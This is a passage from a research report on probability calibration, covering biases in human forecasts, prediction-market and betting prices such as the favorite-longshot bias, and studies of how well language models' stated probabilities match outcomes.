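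An hour of training in probability, which included a warning about overconfidence, cut the error from 4.3 points to 2.0 among people who worked alone and from 2.8 to 0.7 among people who shared information in online teams. The benefits of training and teamwork didn't depend on how close a question was to its end. Years of experience in the tournament made no clear difference to calibration.

### Good forecasters update often and in small steps

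Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how 515 people in the same tournament revised their forecasts. All of them worked alone and had made revisions on at least ten questions. Half of the 481 questions were open for 81 days or more, yet the average forecaster revised only once per question. The average revision was 20 percentage points.

The tournament kept each forecast in force until its author changed it, so many of the forecasts standing near a deadline must have been weeks old. If someone gives a minister a 30% chance of resigning and then forgets about the question, the 30% stays in the data until the last day. The resulting calibration error comes from failing to update the forecast rather than from misjudging the final days.

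Forecasters who updated often were more accurate, and so were those who made small changes. The frequent updaters started no better than anyone else but had improved by their last forecast. Those who made small changes had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. In the last third of the time a question was open, how often people updated still predicted their accuracy, but the size of their updates no longer did.

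Atanasov and colleagues divided forecasters into four groups to separate calibration from discrimination. The Brier scores in their study run from 0 to 2, twice the range used elsewhere in this report.

| Typical updates | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
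| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

The group with small, frequent updates had almost no calibration error, but most of its advantage came from better discrimination.

Forecasters seem to have underreacted slightly when they updated, but a uniform correction would probably do little to improve their accuracy. When the researchers recalculated each person's last forecast as if every update had been 20% to 30% larger, Brier scores improved by only 0.3%. Making every update 30% smaller worsened the scores by up to 4%.

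A separate test, based on the same link between movement and uncertainty, found that most people's forecasts moved too much. People would show both too much movement and slightly too little reaction if they overreacted to minor stories and underreacted to important ones. The tournament data can't confirm this explanation, because nobody measured how strong each piece of news was.

### Why the average forecast is too timid

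Individual forecasters in the tournament were slightly overconfident, and untrained people can be much more so. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. Before they saw any AI predictions, their recalibration slope was about 0.29, so when they said 80%, the true frequency was about 60%. This task tested perception, though, and had no deadline.

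Averages of many people's forecasts, by contrast, tend to be too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Ungar, Mellers and Tetlock, 2014) explains why.

One reason is that probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%. Suppose the evidence justifies 95%, but people make random errors of equal size on the logit scale. Half of them say 99% and half say 81%. The average is 90%, because there was far more room to err downwards than upwards. Averaging the logits instead removes the effect, and taking the median of a large group also avoids it.

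The other reason is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each has an independent clue that justifies 70%. All three are right to say 70%, so the average, the median and the average logit are all 70%. But someone who knew all three clues would multiply the three odds of 7 to 3 and arrive at about 93%. Each forecaster is sensibly cautious about what they don't know, and averaging preserves that caution even though the group knows more than any one of them.

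Both reasons support extremizing the average, meaning moving it away from 50%. How far to move it depends on how much of their information the forecasters have in common. If all three forecasters had seen the same clue, 70% would already be correct, and extremizing would make the forecast less accurate.

Near a deadline, much of the important news is public, so forecasters share more evidence, which should reduce the need to extremize their average forecast. But more probabilities are also close to 0 or 100%, where random errors pull the average towards 50% most strongly. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and a correction fitted to forecasts made months ahead may be wrong for the last week.

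Old forecasts add to the problem. If 80 people have lowered their forecast for the minister to 3.9% with ten days left and 20 have left theirs at 30%, the average is about 9%. Extremizing would correctly lower this average, but so would leaving out the 20 old forecasts.

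## Why are prices wrong, and which causes could pass into a language model?

A price can be a poor probability because traders hold mistaken beliefs, or because something other than belief affects what they will pay. The difference matters for language models because they learn from text and don't trade. Having money tied up until a market resolves probably explains a good part of the bias months ahead, but almost none of it in the last day. Late errors in sports betting look more like the result of mistaken beliefs, though betting data can't fully separate these from a preference for long odds.

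### Money that traders can't use until the end

In the model that Page and Clemen propose, a trader believes that an event has probability q and can buy a contract on it at price p. The contract pays nothing until the event resolves, so the trader divides the future payout by a number β greater than 1. Someone who wants a 10% return for waiting a year has a β of 1.1. Buying is worthwhile only if:

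q > βp

Betting against the event costs 1 − p and is worthwhile only if:

q < 1 − β(1 − p)

Anyone whose belief lies between these two limits stays out of the market. At a price of 80 cents and a β of 1.1, people buy only if they think the event is more than 88% likely, and bet against it only if they think it is less than 78% likely. This no-trade region extends 8 points above the price but only 2 points below it, because betting on the event ties up 80 cents and betting against it ties up only 20.

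If beliefs cluster around or above 80%, more potential buyers than sellers drop out, and the price has to fall. At 20 cents, more potential sellers than buyers drop out, and the price rises. Both prices move towards 50 cents, even if the traders' beliefs are correct on average. This holds for any symmetric spread of beliefs with a single peak, but not for every possible spread.

For traders who want 10% a year, the no-trade region at 80 cents shrinks as follows.

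| Time to resolution | β | Beliefs that lead to no trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.10 | 78% to 88% |
| 1 month | 1.008 | 79.8% to 80.6% |
| 1 day | 1.0003 | 79.99% to 80.02% |

The effect of discounting therefore vanishes at expiration. A smaller pull towards 50 cents can remain because traders have limited budgets.

The model fits the general pattern on Intrade, where the bias was strongest more than 100 days ahead, but it fails at extreme prices. If traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere, nobody should pay more than about 95 cents for a contract with a year left. Some people on Intrade paid more, and prices very close to 0 and 100 cents seemed well calibrated. Page and Clemen suggest that the traders who remain at those prices might enjoy gambling or want to send a message through the price.

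Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, yet the long-horizon bias remained, perhaps because skilled traders had better uses for their money. Someone who makes 2% per trade can earn about 10% in five trades, far more than bank interest. The Intrade data also doesn't rule out the possibility that calibration improves simply because more information arrives.

Le found that political prices were too close to 50% in the last hour before resolution. Discounting can't explain this, because even a trader who wanted a 50% annual return would ask for less than a hundredth of a cent per dollar to wait an hour.

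### Why a near-certain contract can cost 96 cents

Polymarket had a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, "no" traded at around 96 cents. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, point out that a buyer at this price would earn about 4.2%, but only after locking up money for most of the year. The price could therefore stay at 96 cents even if traders were nearly certain that the answer was no.

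One pricing model sets the price equal to the probability multiplied by a discount D, which is below 1 and falls as the wait for payment gets longer. This can't hold for both sides of a market at once, because a yes token and a no token together convert back into $1. If "no" costs 96 cents, "yes" costs about 4. So when the favorite is priced below its probability, the longshot is priced above its own, which looks like a favorite-longshot bias.

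To estimate the discount, Gebele and Matthes looked for Polymarket contracts that stayed at 90 cents or more for at least seven days. They assumed that traders considered the highest-priced contracts at each horizon virtually certain. These prices implied an average required return of 3.1% to 6.9% a year, depending on how they drew the curve.

Before any correction, contracts at 90 cents or more were underpriced by an extra 1.7 cents for every 100 days to settlement. Correcting for the discount removed 48% to 88% of this trend, or 56% to 93% when the discount applied to one set of events was estimated from another.

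These percentages may be too high, because Gebele and Matthes excluded markets whose prices later reversed sharply. A contract with 200 days left has more time to reverse than one with 20, so the exclusion may remove more losing favorites at long horizons. That would create part of the trend they attribute to discounting.

The correction reduced the squared calibration error by 20% for contracts with more than 180 days left, but by only about 1% for those with 30 days or less. Some discount can remain even after the outcome is obvious, because Polymarket pays out only once someone has proposed an answer and a two-hour period for objections has passed. This delay might keep a winning contract at 99.9 cents, but it can't explain 80-cent contracts that win 90% of the time.

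Market rules also affect the discount. In some Polymarket events with several candidates, traders can convert bets against different candidates partly back into cash. Near-certain prices are closer to $1 in these events and on Kalshi, which pays interest on collateral. Yet Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshots lost 7.8% per contract where traders could free up collateral this way and 5.9% where they couldn't. If tied-up collateral were the main reason for longshot losses, the losses should have been smaller where traders could free it up. The two groups contain different events, so the comparison doesn't show that freeing up collateral makes losses worse.

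### Fees and the maker's profit

In the data that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged each side of a trade about 7 cents × p × (1 − p) per contract, where p is the contract's price in dollars. Both sides pay the same fee, so it is a much larger share of the price for a cheap contract (about 7% at 5 cents) than for an expensive one (about 0.35% at 95 cents).

In their model, makers want a profit on the offers they post. Suppose a maker offers a yes contract to a taker. The maker is then betting against the event, and the price must satisfy:

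price = true probability − δ + fee + γ × maker's stake

Here γ is the return the maker wants, and the stake is 1 minus the price, plus the fee. The maker underestimates the event's probability by δ, which makes the offer too generous. Bürgi and colleagues found that a γ of about 4% and a δ of half a percentage point roughly reproduced the returns on Kalshi. The table shows the prices these values imply.

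| True probability | Price the taker pays | Taker's average return before fees |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 cents | −78% |
| 5% | 8.7 cents | −43% |
| 50% | 53.2 cents | −6% |
| 95% | 95.0 cents | about 0% |

A maker who sells a 5% longshot has to stake about 92 cents, so a 4% return requires a profit of 3.7 cents. The taker pays this on top of the 5 cents the contract is worth. On a 95% favorite, the maker stakes about 5 cents and needs a profit of only a fifth of a cent.

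Makers also lose money on cheap contracts, which is why the model needs δ. A maker who mistakes a 1% chance for 1.5% and wants a 4% return will pay up to 1.44 cents, including the fee. At that price, the maker loses 31% on average.

This model doesn't depend on the time left before resolution. If makers want 4% on every trade, whether the wait is ten days or ten minutes, the bias should last until the final trade, as it did on Kalshi. The model doesn't predict that the bias will grow, although Bürgi and colleagues interpret makers' heavy losses at the last trade as a possible sign that makers become more over-optimistic near the end.

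Fees themselves matter little. The average Kalshi contract lost 20% before fees and 22% after. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshots on Polymarket lost 5.2% per contract even in markets with no reported fee.

Accepting someone else's offer mattered more. Per contract, buyers of Polymarket longshots lost 31.2% when they accepted an offer and 3.5% when they posted one. Per dollar, the losses were 22.2% and 17.6%, so buyers who posted offers also lost a lot.

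Outdated offers don't seem to explain most of the patient buyers' losses. If the buyers lost mainly because bad news arrived and someone sold to them before they could withdraw their offers, prices should fall soon after the purchase. Among longshot purchases that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe could follow throughout, the price was 4.9% higher after five minutes and 7.0% higher after an hour, but the purchases lost 36% by resolution. The five-minute and one-hour prices come from completed trades, however, and may overstate what the buyers could have sold for.

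### Bettors who wait until the last minute

At a racetrack with a common betting pool, nobody knows the final odds until betting closes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2003), in *Late Informed Betting and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, argue that this can produce the bias without anyone making a mistake. Bettors with private information wait until the last minute so that others can't copy them, then all bet at once without seeing each other's bets.

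Suppose two horses look evenly matched, and ten people each have an independent tip that is right 60% of the time. All ten bet a dollar at the last moment, seven on horse A and three on horse B, so A has 70% of the pool. But seven tips against three imply odds of (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about 5 to 1, in A's favor, which makes A's true chance about 84%. Bettors can infer from the final odds that A was underpriced, but betting has closed by then.

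If the tips were right only 52% of the time, the same seven bets would justify a 58% chance, and A would be overpriced. Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias* similarly finds that the direction of the bias depends on the amount of private information relative to noise.

*Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?* (Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory on Japanese horse races from 2004 to 2023, using odds recorded every five minutes. Bettors placed nearly half the money in the last five minutes. Among horses with similar final odds, those whose odds had shortened in the last five minutes returned more than those whose odds had lengthened. Changes between 30 and five minutes before the race showed no such pattern.

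The theory predicts this if late money is well informed and the final odds don't fully reflect it. Once Hanyu and colleagues accounted for late changes, the favorite-longshot bias became markedly weaker but didn't disappear. The odds five minutes before the race were also biased. Late informed betting therefore seems to explain only part of the bias.

The theory also applies much better to racetracks than to exchanges. It relies on bettors being unable to respond to the final odds (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2009, *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?*). Traders on Kalshi or Betfair can see a price that is too low and buy until it rises.

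### Mistaken beliefs or a taste for long odds?

Suppose a horse has a 1% chance of winning but people bet on it as if the chance were 1.6%. They may overestimate small probabilities, or they may know the true chance and enjoy a bet that could pay 60 to 1. Snowberg and Wolfers show that bets on a single winner can't separate these explanations, because any pattern of odds could come from some curve of mistaken probabilities or, equally well, from some taste for risk.

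The 1.6% figure comes from a standard probability-weighting formula that fits their racing data closely. The same formula turns a true 90% into about 88%. Both errors are small in probability, but the longshot error is very expensive for the bettor.

To separate the two explanations, they used bets on combinations of horses. An exacta requires the first two horses in the right order, a quinella the first two in either order, and a trifecta the first three in order. If people misjudge probabilities, they should misjudge each step and multiply the results:

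exacta odds + 1 = (odds of A winning + 1) × (odds of B coming second if A wins + 1)

If people love risk, the price should depend on how risky the whole bet is. Single bets on horses at odds from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1 lose about 18%, so misperception implies similar losses on both possible exactas for a 4-to-1 horse and a 9-to-1 horse. Love of risk implies a larger loss on the less likely exacta, in which the 9-to-1 horse wins and the 4-to-1 horse comes second.

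Snowberg and Wolfers fitted both theories to single bets, then used them to predict the prices of the combinations.

| Bet | Average error, love of risk | Average error, misperception | Bets where misperception was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

Misperception did better on all three, though it was still far from accurate. It also did better without the simplifying assumption about which horse comes second.

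The test is less decisive than the table suggests, because it assumes that people judge the probability of a combination one step at a time. If they instead misjudged the combined probability directly, their bets would look exactly like those of people who love risk. Snowberg and Wolfers also note that the distorted probabilities could reflect preferences about gambles instead of beliefs. A bettor may treat a 1% chance as if it were 1.6% without believing that it is.

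Kalshi's parlays, which pay out only if several results all happen, seem to fit misperception less well. Moshrefi studied parlays on separate games whose individual prices were well calibrated at the time. If people misjudged only the individual games, a parlay should cost the product of those prices. This was roughly true for two to four games, but the median parlay cost 7% more than the product for eight games and 22% more for ten. The extra cost could reflect a love of big payouts or a markup by the sellers, and Moshrefi can't tell which.

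Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tracked individual Polymarket accounts to look for people with a taste for longshots. The 10% of accounts that had shown the strongest tendency to buy longshots made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value. They lost 22.0%, compared with 20.3% for everyone else. This taste persists in some accounts, but they don't bear an unusual share of the losses.

Their evidence on misperception is mixed too. Prices were generally too close to 50%, but not in sport, where a general habit of misjudging probabilities should also affect them. Inexperience doesn't fully explain the pattern either, since even the most experienced fifth of accounts lost 21.6% on longshots.

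Prices can also be wrong because people disagree. Whelan shows that when gamblers disagree and bookmakers dislike risk, the bias can appear in fixed odds. The gamblers' average belief could then be correct even though the odds are wrong.

### Which beliefs could change near the end?

A fixed tendency to overestimate small chances should affect a 5% chance equally a month or a minute before resolution. It therefore can't easily explain why soccer prices are fair at kickoff but become biased at the same probabilities late in the match.

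This timing fits much better with traders overrating comebacks. Fans may remember famous last-minute wins and forget the hundreds of games in which the trailing team lost. Favorites should then be underpriced when a game is nearly over, even if nothing has happened for several minutes. If traders are only slow to react to strong news, the error should follow a goal and then fade. Late soccer prices show some of both patterns, since the error after a goal shrinks quickly but doesn't vanish.

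Desperation is a less convincing explanation. Some early studies suggested that racetrack bettors avoid favorites in the last race of the day because they need a big win to recover their losses. Snowberg and Wolfers had much more data and found no statistically significant difference between the last race and the others.

People may also start by giving every listed option the same probability and then adjust too little. Page and Clemen cite experiments in which this bias affected market prices, and suggestive evidence from real markets. With ten options, the bias pulls each estimate towards 10%. It should weaken as evidence accumulates, so it is a better explanation for errors months before resolution than for errors in the last minutes.

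None of these beliefs explains why weather favorites are overpriced in the last 12 hours. Overestimating small chances, overrating comebacks and starting from equal probabilities would all make favorites too cheap.

### Hedging would push late prices the other way

Moshrefi attributes the late error in Kalshi's sports prices to traders who want to escape losing positions. Suppose a trader bought contracts on a team at 60 cents, and the team is now losing and trades at 20 cents. The trader can limit the loss to 40 cents per contract by buying the other team at 80 cents, but might be frightened enough to pay 85 cents.

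If many people did this, the favorite's price would rise above its true probability. A favorite with an 80% chance might cost 85 cents, so contracts at 85 cents would win only 80% of the time. In Moshrefi's data, however, late favorites are too cheap.

The paper reports the direction of the error correctly but later describes prices as pulled away from 50%, which would produce the opposite pattern, and it doesn't resolve the contradiction.

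The confusion probably comes from which variable is treated as the input. Psychologists usually fit the probability-weighting formula with the true probability as the input and the probability people act on as the output, so an exponent below 1 means that people overweight small chances. Moshrefi uses the price as the input and the true frequency as the output, and gets an exponent above 1. Swapping them turns an exponent of α into 1/α, which is below 1. The result therefore has the same direction as the classic pattern, although Moshrefi presents it as the opposite.

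A different kind of hedging could make the favorite too cheap. Traders who hold the favorite might sell early to lock in a profit, or buy the longshot as insurance. Nobody has tested this on Kalshi. Moshrefi mentions other possible causes, including uninformed traders arriving late and informed ones leaving, but says that separating them would require data on individual traders and their offers. Some of the apparent error may also come from sorting trades by when the game ended, so the actual mispricing may be smaller than the hockey curve suggests.

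### What could a language model inherit?

A language model has no money locked up and pays no trading fees, so it lacks a trader's reasons for putting a near-certain event at 96%. It could still give Christ's return in 2025 a 4% chance if it had learned from web pages that reported the Polymarket price as a probability. Distortions caused by fees, collateral or late betting can reach a model only if it copies published prices or odds.

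A language model could copy market prices from many texts, since newspapers and political commentators now quote them as probabilities. A price published six months before an election includes a discount for the six-month wait. A model that repeats that price the day before the vote would repeat the discount too, even though the wait is almost over.

A language model can pick up mistaken beliefs from its training text, without any market. People write that anything can happen, describe unlikely dangers at length, and retell great comebacks far more often than routine wins. A model trained on this text could learn to overestimate unlikely outcomes. But the text also includes final scores and election results, from which the model could learn how often such outcomes happen, so it won't necessarily inherit the errors.

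Whether longshot prices reflect beliefs or tastes therefore affects how the error could reach a language model. A gambler who knows that a horse has a 1% chance, and bets on it for fun, has no false probability to write down, so that taste could reach a model only through the odds. A gambler who really thinks the chance is 1.6% might also pass on the error in ordinary writing.

The two routes predict different results in tests of a model's stated probabilities.

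| Test | If the model copies prices | If it has learned mistaken beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about events with no market or published odds | The error mostly disappears | The error remains |
| Delay the payout but not the event | Near-certain events get lower probabilities if the model has learned how prices respond to delay | The delay makes no difference |
| Compare subjects | Errors match each market, such as timid politics and overconfident weather favorites | Errors follow the type of reasoning, whatever the subject |
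| Compare months ahead with the last day | Probabilities are most timid months ahead, as prices are | The error is largest where people misjudge most, such as after decisive late news |
| Split one option into several | Probabilities change only if published prices do | The combined probability of the new options rises |

Questions with published prices can't fully show whether a model copied an error from prices or learned it from ordinary writing, because prices can reflect traders' mistaken beliefs. If traders overrate comebacks, a model that copies late odds will overrate them too. Events that nobody has priced provide a cleaner test of whether the model learned the error from ordinary writing.

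## Do language models' stated probabilities show the human pattern?

Language models don't consistently overrate longshots and underrate favorites. Without access to news, they tend to make the opposite error, treating likely events as more certain than they are. In two studies of the 2026 soccer World Cup, models with web access gave probabilities close to the betting odds. Few studies test models specifically for a favorite-longshot bias, so readers often have to infer the direction of the error from the studies' calibration tables.

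### Without news, Claude was too extreme at both ends

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 Kalshi questions that closed in October and November 2025. Nel gave the models each question and its rules, but no news or prices. The models' training data ended between April and October 2025, so some had information that was about seven months old. Nel instructed them to be calibrated and to give a yes or no answer and the probability of yes.

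Claude Opus 4.5, made by the company Anthropic, did best. The table groups its forecasts by stated probability.

| Average stated probability | Forecasts | How often the answer was yes |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 36 | 19.4% |
| 15.1% | 32 | 18.8% |
| 24.8% | 42 | 33.3% |
| 35.9% | 31 | 35.5% |
| 43.9% | 36 | 33.3% |
| 56.6% | 34 | 35.3% |
| 64.1% | 29 | 72.4% |
| 75.1% | 24 | 54.2% |
| 85.4% | 16 | 68.8% |
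| 94.6% | 20 | 70.0% |

Claude underrated longshots and overrated favorites, the reverse of the classic bias. The groups are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the errors at the two ends. With 20 forecasts, the margin of error around a frequency of 70% runs from about 48% to 85%, still well below 94.6%.

A recalibration line fitted to these ten groups has a slope of about 0.5, while Le's slopes for Kalshi prices more than a month before closing were above 1 in five of six subjects. The questions and dates differ, but Claude erred in the opposite direction from the traders.

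Claude's forecasts also contained very little information about these events. Their Brier score was 0.227, only slightly better than the 0.24 a forecaster would have scored by giving every question a 40% chance.

### A scoring problem in the other KalshiBench results

The other four models look far worse calibrated, with expected calibration errors from 0.284 to 0.395, compared with 0.120 for Claude. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave a probability of 90% or more, the answer was yes only 34% of the time.

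These figures are probably wrong. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions but gave a probability below 50% only once. Most likely, it gave its confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of yes. A confident "no" would then come with the number 95, which Nel scored as a 95% chance of yes. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "yes" 96 times but gave 257 probabilities above 50%, and Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 have similar mismatches. Claude's answers and probabilities mostly agree.

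Nel's average confidence figures avoid the problem because they appear to count a 5% chance of yes as 95% confidence in no. They can be compared with how often each model's answer was right.

| Model | Average confidence | Correct answers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
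| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

All five models were still overconfident, but by much less than the calibration errors suggest. When GPT-5.2 was more than 90% confident, about 28% of its answers were wrong.

Nel also concludes that longer reasoning makes calibration worse, mainly on the evidence that GPT-5.2 wrote the most and had the largest calibration error. But the mismatch distorts GPT-5.2's score the most, so the conclusion loses much of its support.

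### With news, older models still overrated likely events

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave twelve models 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, each with short summaries of up to 30 news articles. The models made their forecasts an average of 38 days before resolution. They were released between mid-2024 and mid-2025, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

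Most of the models were overconfident about events they considered likely, as Claude was on KalshiBench. GPT-4.1 was close to perfectly calibrated up to about 70%, but events it rated above that happened much less often than it predicted. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, gave near-certain probabilities to events that happened about half the time. Below 10%, the models were reasonably well calibrated.

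Changing the prompt could reverse the error. Lu also asked the models to write a scene in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discussed the outcome on the day the question resolved. With this prompt and the same news articles, two versions of Claude Sonnet gave probabilities near 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. Most models also became less accurate. The newer Claude Sonnet's Brier score rose from 0.181 to 0.235 on the main set of 334 questions.

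The same models could seem overconfident or underconfident depending on the prompt. A stated probability depends partly on the kind of text the model is writing, so a single calibration curve doesn't describe a fixed belief inside the model.

The paper is better known for its claim that expert forecasters did far better than the models. OpenAI's o3, the best model on the main set, had a Brier score of 0.135, and Lu compares this with 0.0225 for the experts. But the experts' figure is their median score across questions, while o3's is an average. A median of 0.0225 means that the experts gave about 85% to the outcome that happened on a typical question, but it doesn't reflect how badly wrong they were on their worst questions.

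The experts' average score was 0.157 on the 157 main questions they answered, slightly worse than o3's average on all 334. On a separate set, the experts averaged 0.122 on 41 questions and o3 averaged about 0.138 on 130. Neither result clearly shows which was better, because the experts and the model answered different questions and the experts' margins of error are wide. Lu reports no calibration curve for the experts, so we can't tell from the study whether people and models made the same errors.

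### A moderate error on Polymarket, but no direction

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used a much larger set, 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. They tested four Claude models and two older Qwen models, giving them only the text of each question.

On questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, the Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall frequency of yes would have scored about 0.216. The larger Qwen model did about as well as that rule, and the smaller one did worse.

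Li and colleagues treat these later questions as unseen by the Claude models. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data ran until January 2026, and about 480 of its 1,152 later questions had resolved by then. The model scored no better than the other Claude models, so any answers in its training data didn't help it much.

They also split the Brier score of Claude Opus into its parts.

| | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Resolved from 30 June 2025 |
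|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Discrimination | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Claude was worse at telling which of the later events would happen, presumably because their outcomes weren't in its training data. Its score still improved, partly because it was better calibrated and partly because the later outcomes were less evenly split between yes and no.

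A calibration error of 0.012 is an average squared gap, so it corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5's average squared gap on KalshiBench is about 0.020, but small groups inflate this number. With 300 questions in ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would appear to have an error of about 0.006. Without this noise, the errors in the two studies are roughly the same size, even though one study emphasizes overconfidence and the other describes models that hedge.

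Li and colleagues infer hedging because the models made large errors on the same questions. Among the Claude models, the correlation between these errors rose from 0.53 on older events to 0.75 on newer ones. Either hedging or overconfidence could produce shared errors. If every model gives about 30% to every question, they will all do badly when the answer is yes, and if four models all give 95% to the same events, they will all do badly when those events don't happen. The paper doesn't break down errors by probability range, so its results can't show whether the Claude models' probabilities were too close to 50% or too far from it.

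### At the World Cup, models stayed close to the odds

The 2026 World Cup allowed a direct comparison between chatbots and bookmakers. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four chatbots on all 104 matches. The chatbots ran on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok, and could search the web. About 24 hours before each kickoff, they gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw.

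All four were underconfident about the result they gave the highest probability. This looks like half of the human pattern, but the bookmakers' odds had the same error. Favorites with an implied probability of around 48% won 62% of the time, and those at around 62% won 78% of the time. The odds were well calibrated for strong favorites, at around 81%.

Much of this may have been luck. Whelan found almost no error in prices just before kickoff across a far larger set of soccer matches. When favorites do well in a single tournament, even sensible forecasts will look underconfident. Ding and colleagues also used mostly early odds from one bookmaker, which may be less accurate than prices at kickoff.

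The chatbots' probabilities correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the betting odds. The simplest explanation is that they read the odds and adjusted them slightly, though Gemini mentioned odds in only 12% of its explanations and its forecasts still followed them closely. Gemini may have used the odds without mentioning them, or reached similar probabilities from team news and past results.

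Each chatbot could also bet up to $100 of virtual money on each match. Claude bet against the bookmakers' favorite in 58% of its 73 bets and lost 18% of the money it staked. These bets resemble a gambler's preference for longshots, but underdogs were a bad bet in this tournament, and staking $100 on every favorite would have made $1,041 in profit.

Such bets are also weak evidence about beliefs, since a preference for risk could produce them too. Claude's stated probabilities, which stayed close to the odds, are better evidence.

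In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same 104 matches, with and without web search. They collected 8,736 forecasts at three times: before each stage of the tournament, 24 hours before kickoff and two hours before kickoff. They found no consistent calibration error. For example, the models gave draws an average chance of 24.7%, and 27.9% of matches were draws, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

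This is compatible with the underconfidence that Ding and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Ding and colleagues looked only at the result to which each model gave the highest probability. Schröder and colleagues averaged the seven models' probabilities, included forecasts made without search, and drew separate curves for home wins, draws and away wins. Both studies use the same 104 results, so they don't provide independent evidence about favorites.

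Searching the web improved the models' average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512, on a scale from 0 to 2 for three-way results. Forecasting two hours before kickoff instead of 24 improved the score by only another 0.002. With search, the share of the models' explanations that mentioned odds or markets rose by 60 percentage points. Gemini, the best model, scored 0.497 two hours before kickoff, practically the same as the bookmakers' closing odds (0.498).

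That comparison covers only forecasts made with search, and it doesn't separate favorites from longshots. Forecasts made without search would test for inherited errors better, because the model couldn't copy the odds. If those forecasts underrated favorites more than the closing odds did, the error would have to come from the model itself.

The models also gave each of the 48 teams a probability of reaching the semifinals. These probabilities should add up to four, since four teams get there, and a forecaster who overrates many longshots would tend to produce a higher total. Several forecasts had totals other than four, but the size of the error varied greatly between models, which doesn't suggest a shared bias.

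### How overconfidence and hedging can both be right

The table compares the direction of the error in each study.

| Study | Models | Information | Likely events | Unlikely events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nel | Claude Opus 4.5 | Question and rules | Overrated | Underrated |
| Lu, direct prompt | Twelve models from 2024–2025 | News summaries | Overrated | About right below 10% |
| Lu, story prompt | Two versions of Claude Sonnet | News summaries | Underrated | Not reported |
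| Li and colleagues | Four Claude and two Qwen models | Question only | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ding and colleagues | Four chatbots from 2026 | Web search | Underrated, as in the odds | Not reported |
| Schröder and colleagues | Seven models, mostly from 2026 | With and without search | No consistent error | No consistent error |

Access to news could explain much of the difference. Suppose a model's training data ends in April, when 100 candidates each have a 90% chance of winning an election in November. By October, scandals have cut the chances of 25 candidates to 50%, while the other 75 still have a 90% chance. A model without news still gives all 100 candidates 90%, but only about 80 of them win, so it looks overconfident. With access to news, it would give those 25 candidates 50% and be well calibrated. The model reasons equally well in both cases, but without news it doesn't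 allow for what may have changed.

Prompts can also push models toward underconfidence. Schröder and colleagues told models to "not overstate certainty" in their World Cup prompt. If the model in the example has read the news and then lowers its 90% forecasts to 80% to be safe, it becomes underconfident. But such an instruction doesn't guarantee underconfidence. Nel also asked for calibration in the prompt, and the models were still overconfident.

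The choice of questions also affects calibration. Soccer offers plenty of past results and public odds, but there may be little evidence on a Kalshi question such as whether a company executive will mention a certain word. When evidence is scarce, a model can hedge by staying near the overall share of questions that resolve yes, or become overconfident by treating a plausible story as strong evidence. It may do both in the same set of questions.

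Newer models may also be better calibrated. Lu notes that models of the GPT-3 generation tended to give very high or very low probabilities, and did worse than always answering 50%. But the newest models in the table also had web search, so these studies can't separate the effects of a better model and better information. Yang and colleagues' Prophet Arena comes closer to a fair comparison because it tests many models on the same events and supplies news and prices.

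### Models read "unlikely" as more likely than people do

A model might still have learned a biased sense of probability from ordinary writing. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest disagreement was about "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people put at about 37%. People also disagree among themselves about this word, and tend to place it either near zero or near 50%.

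The models gave most of the other expressions, including "unlikely" and "likely", higher numbers than people do. The higher number for "unlikely" resembles the overrating of longshots, but raising "likely" would also overrate favorites.

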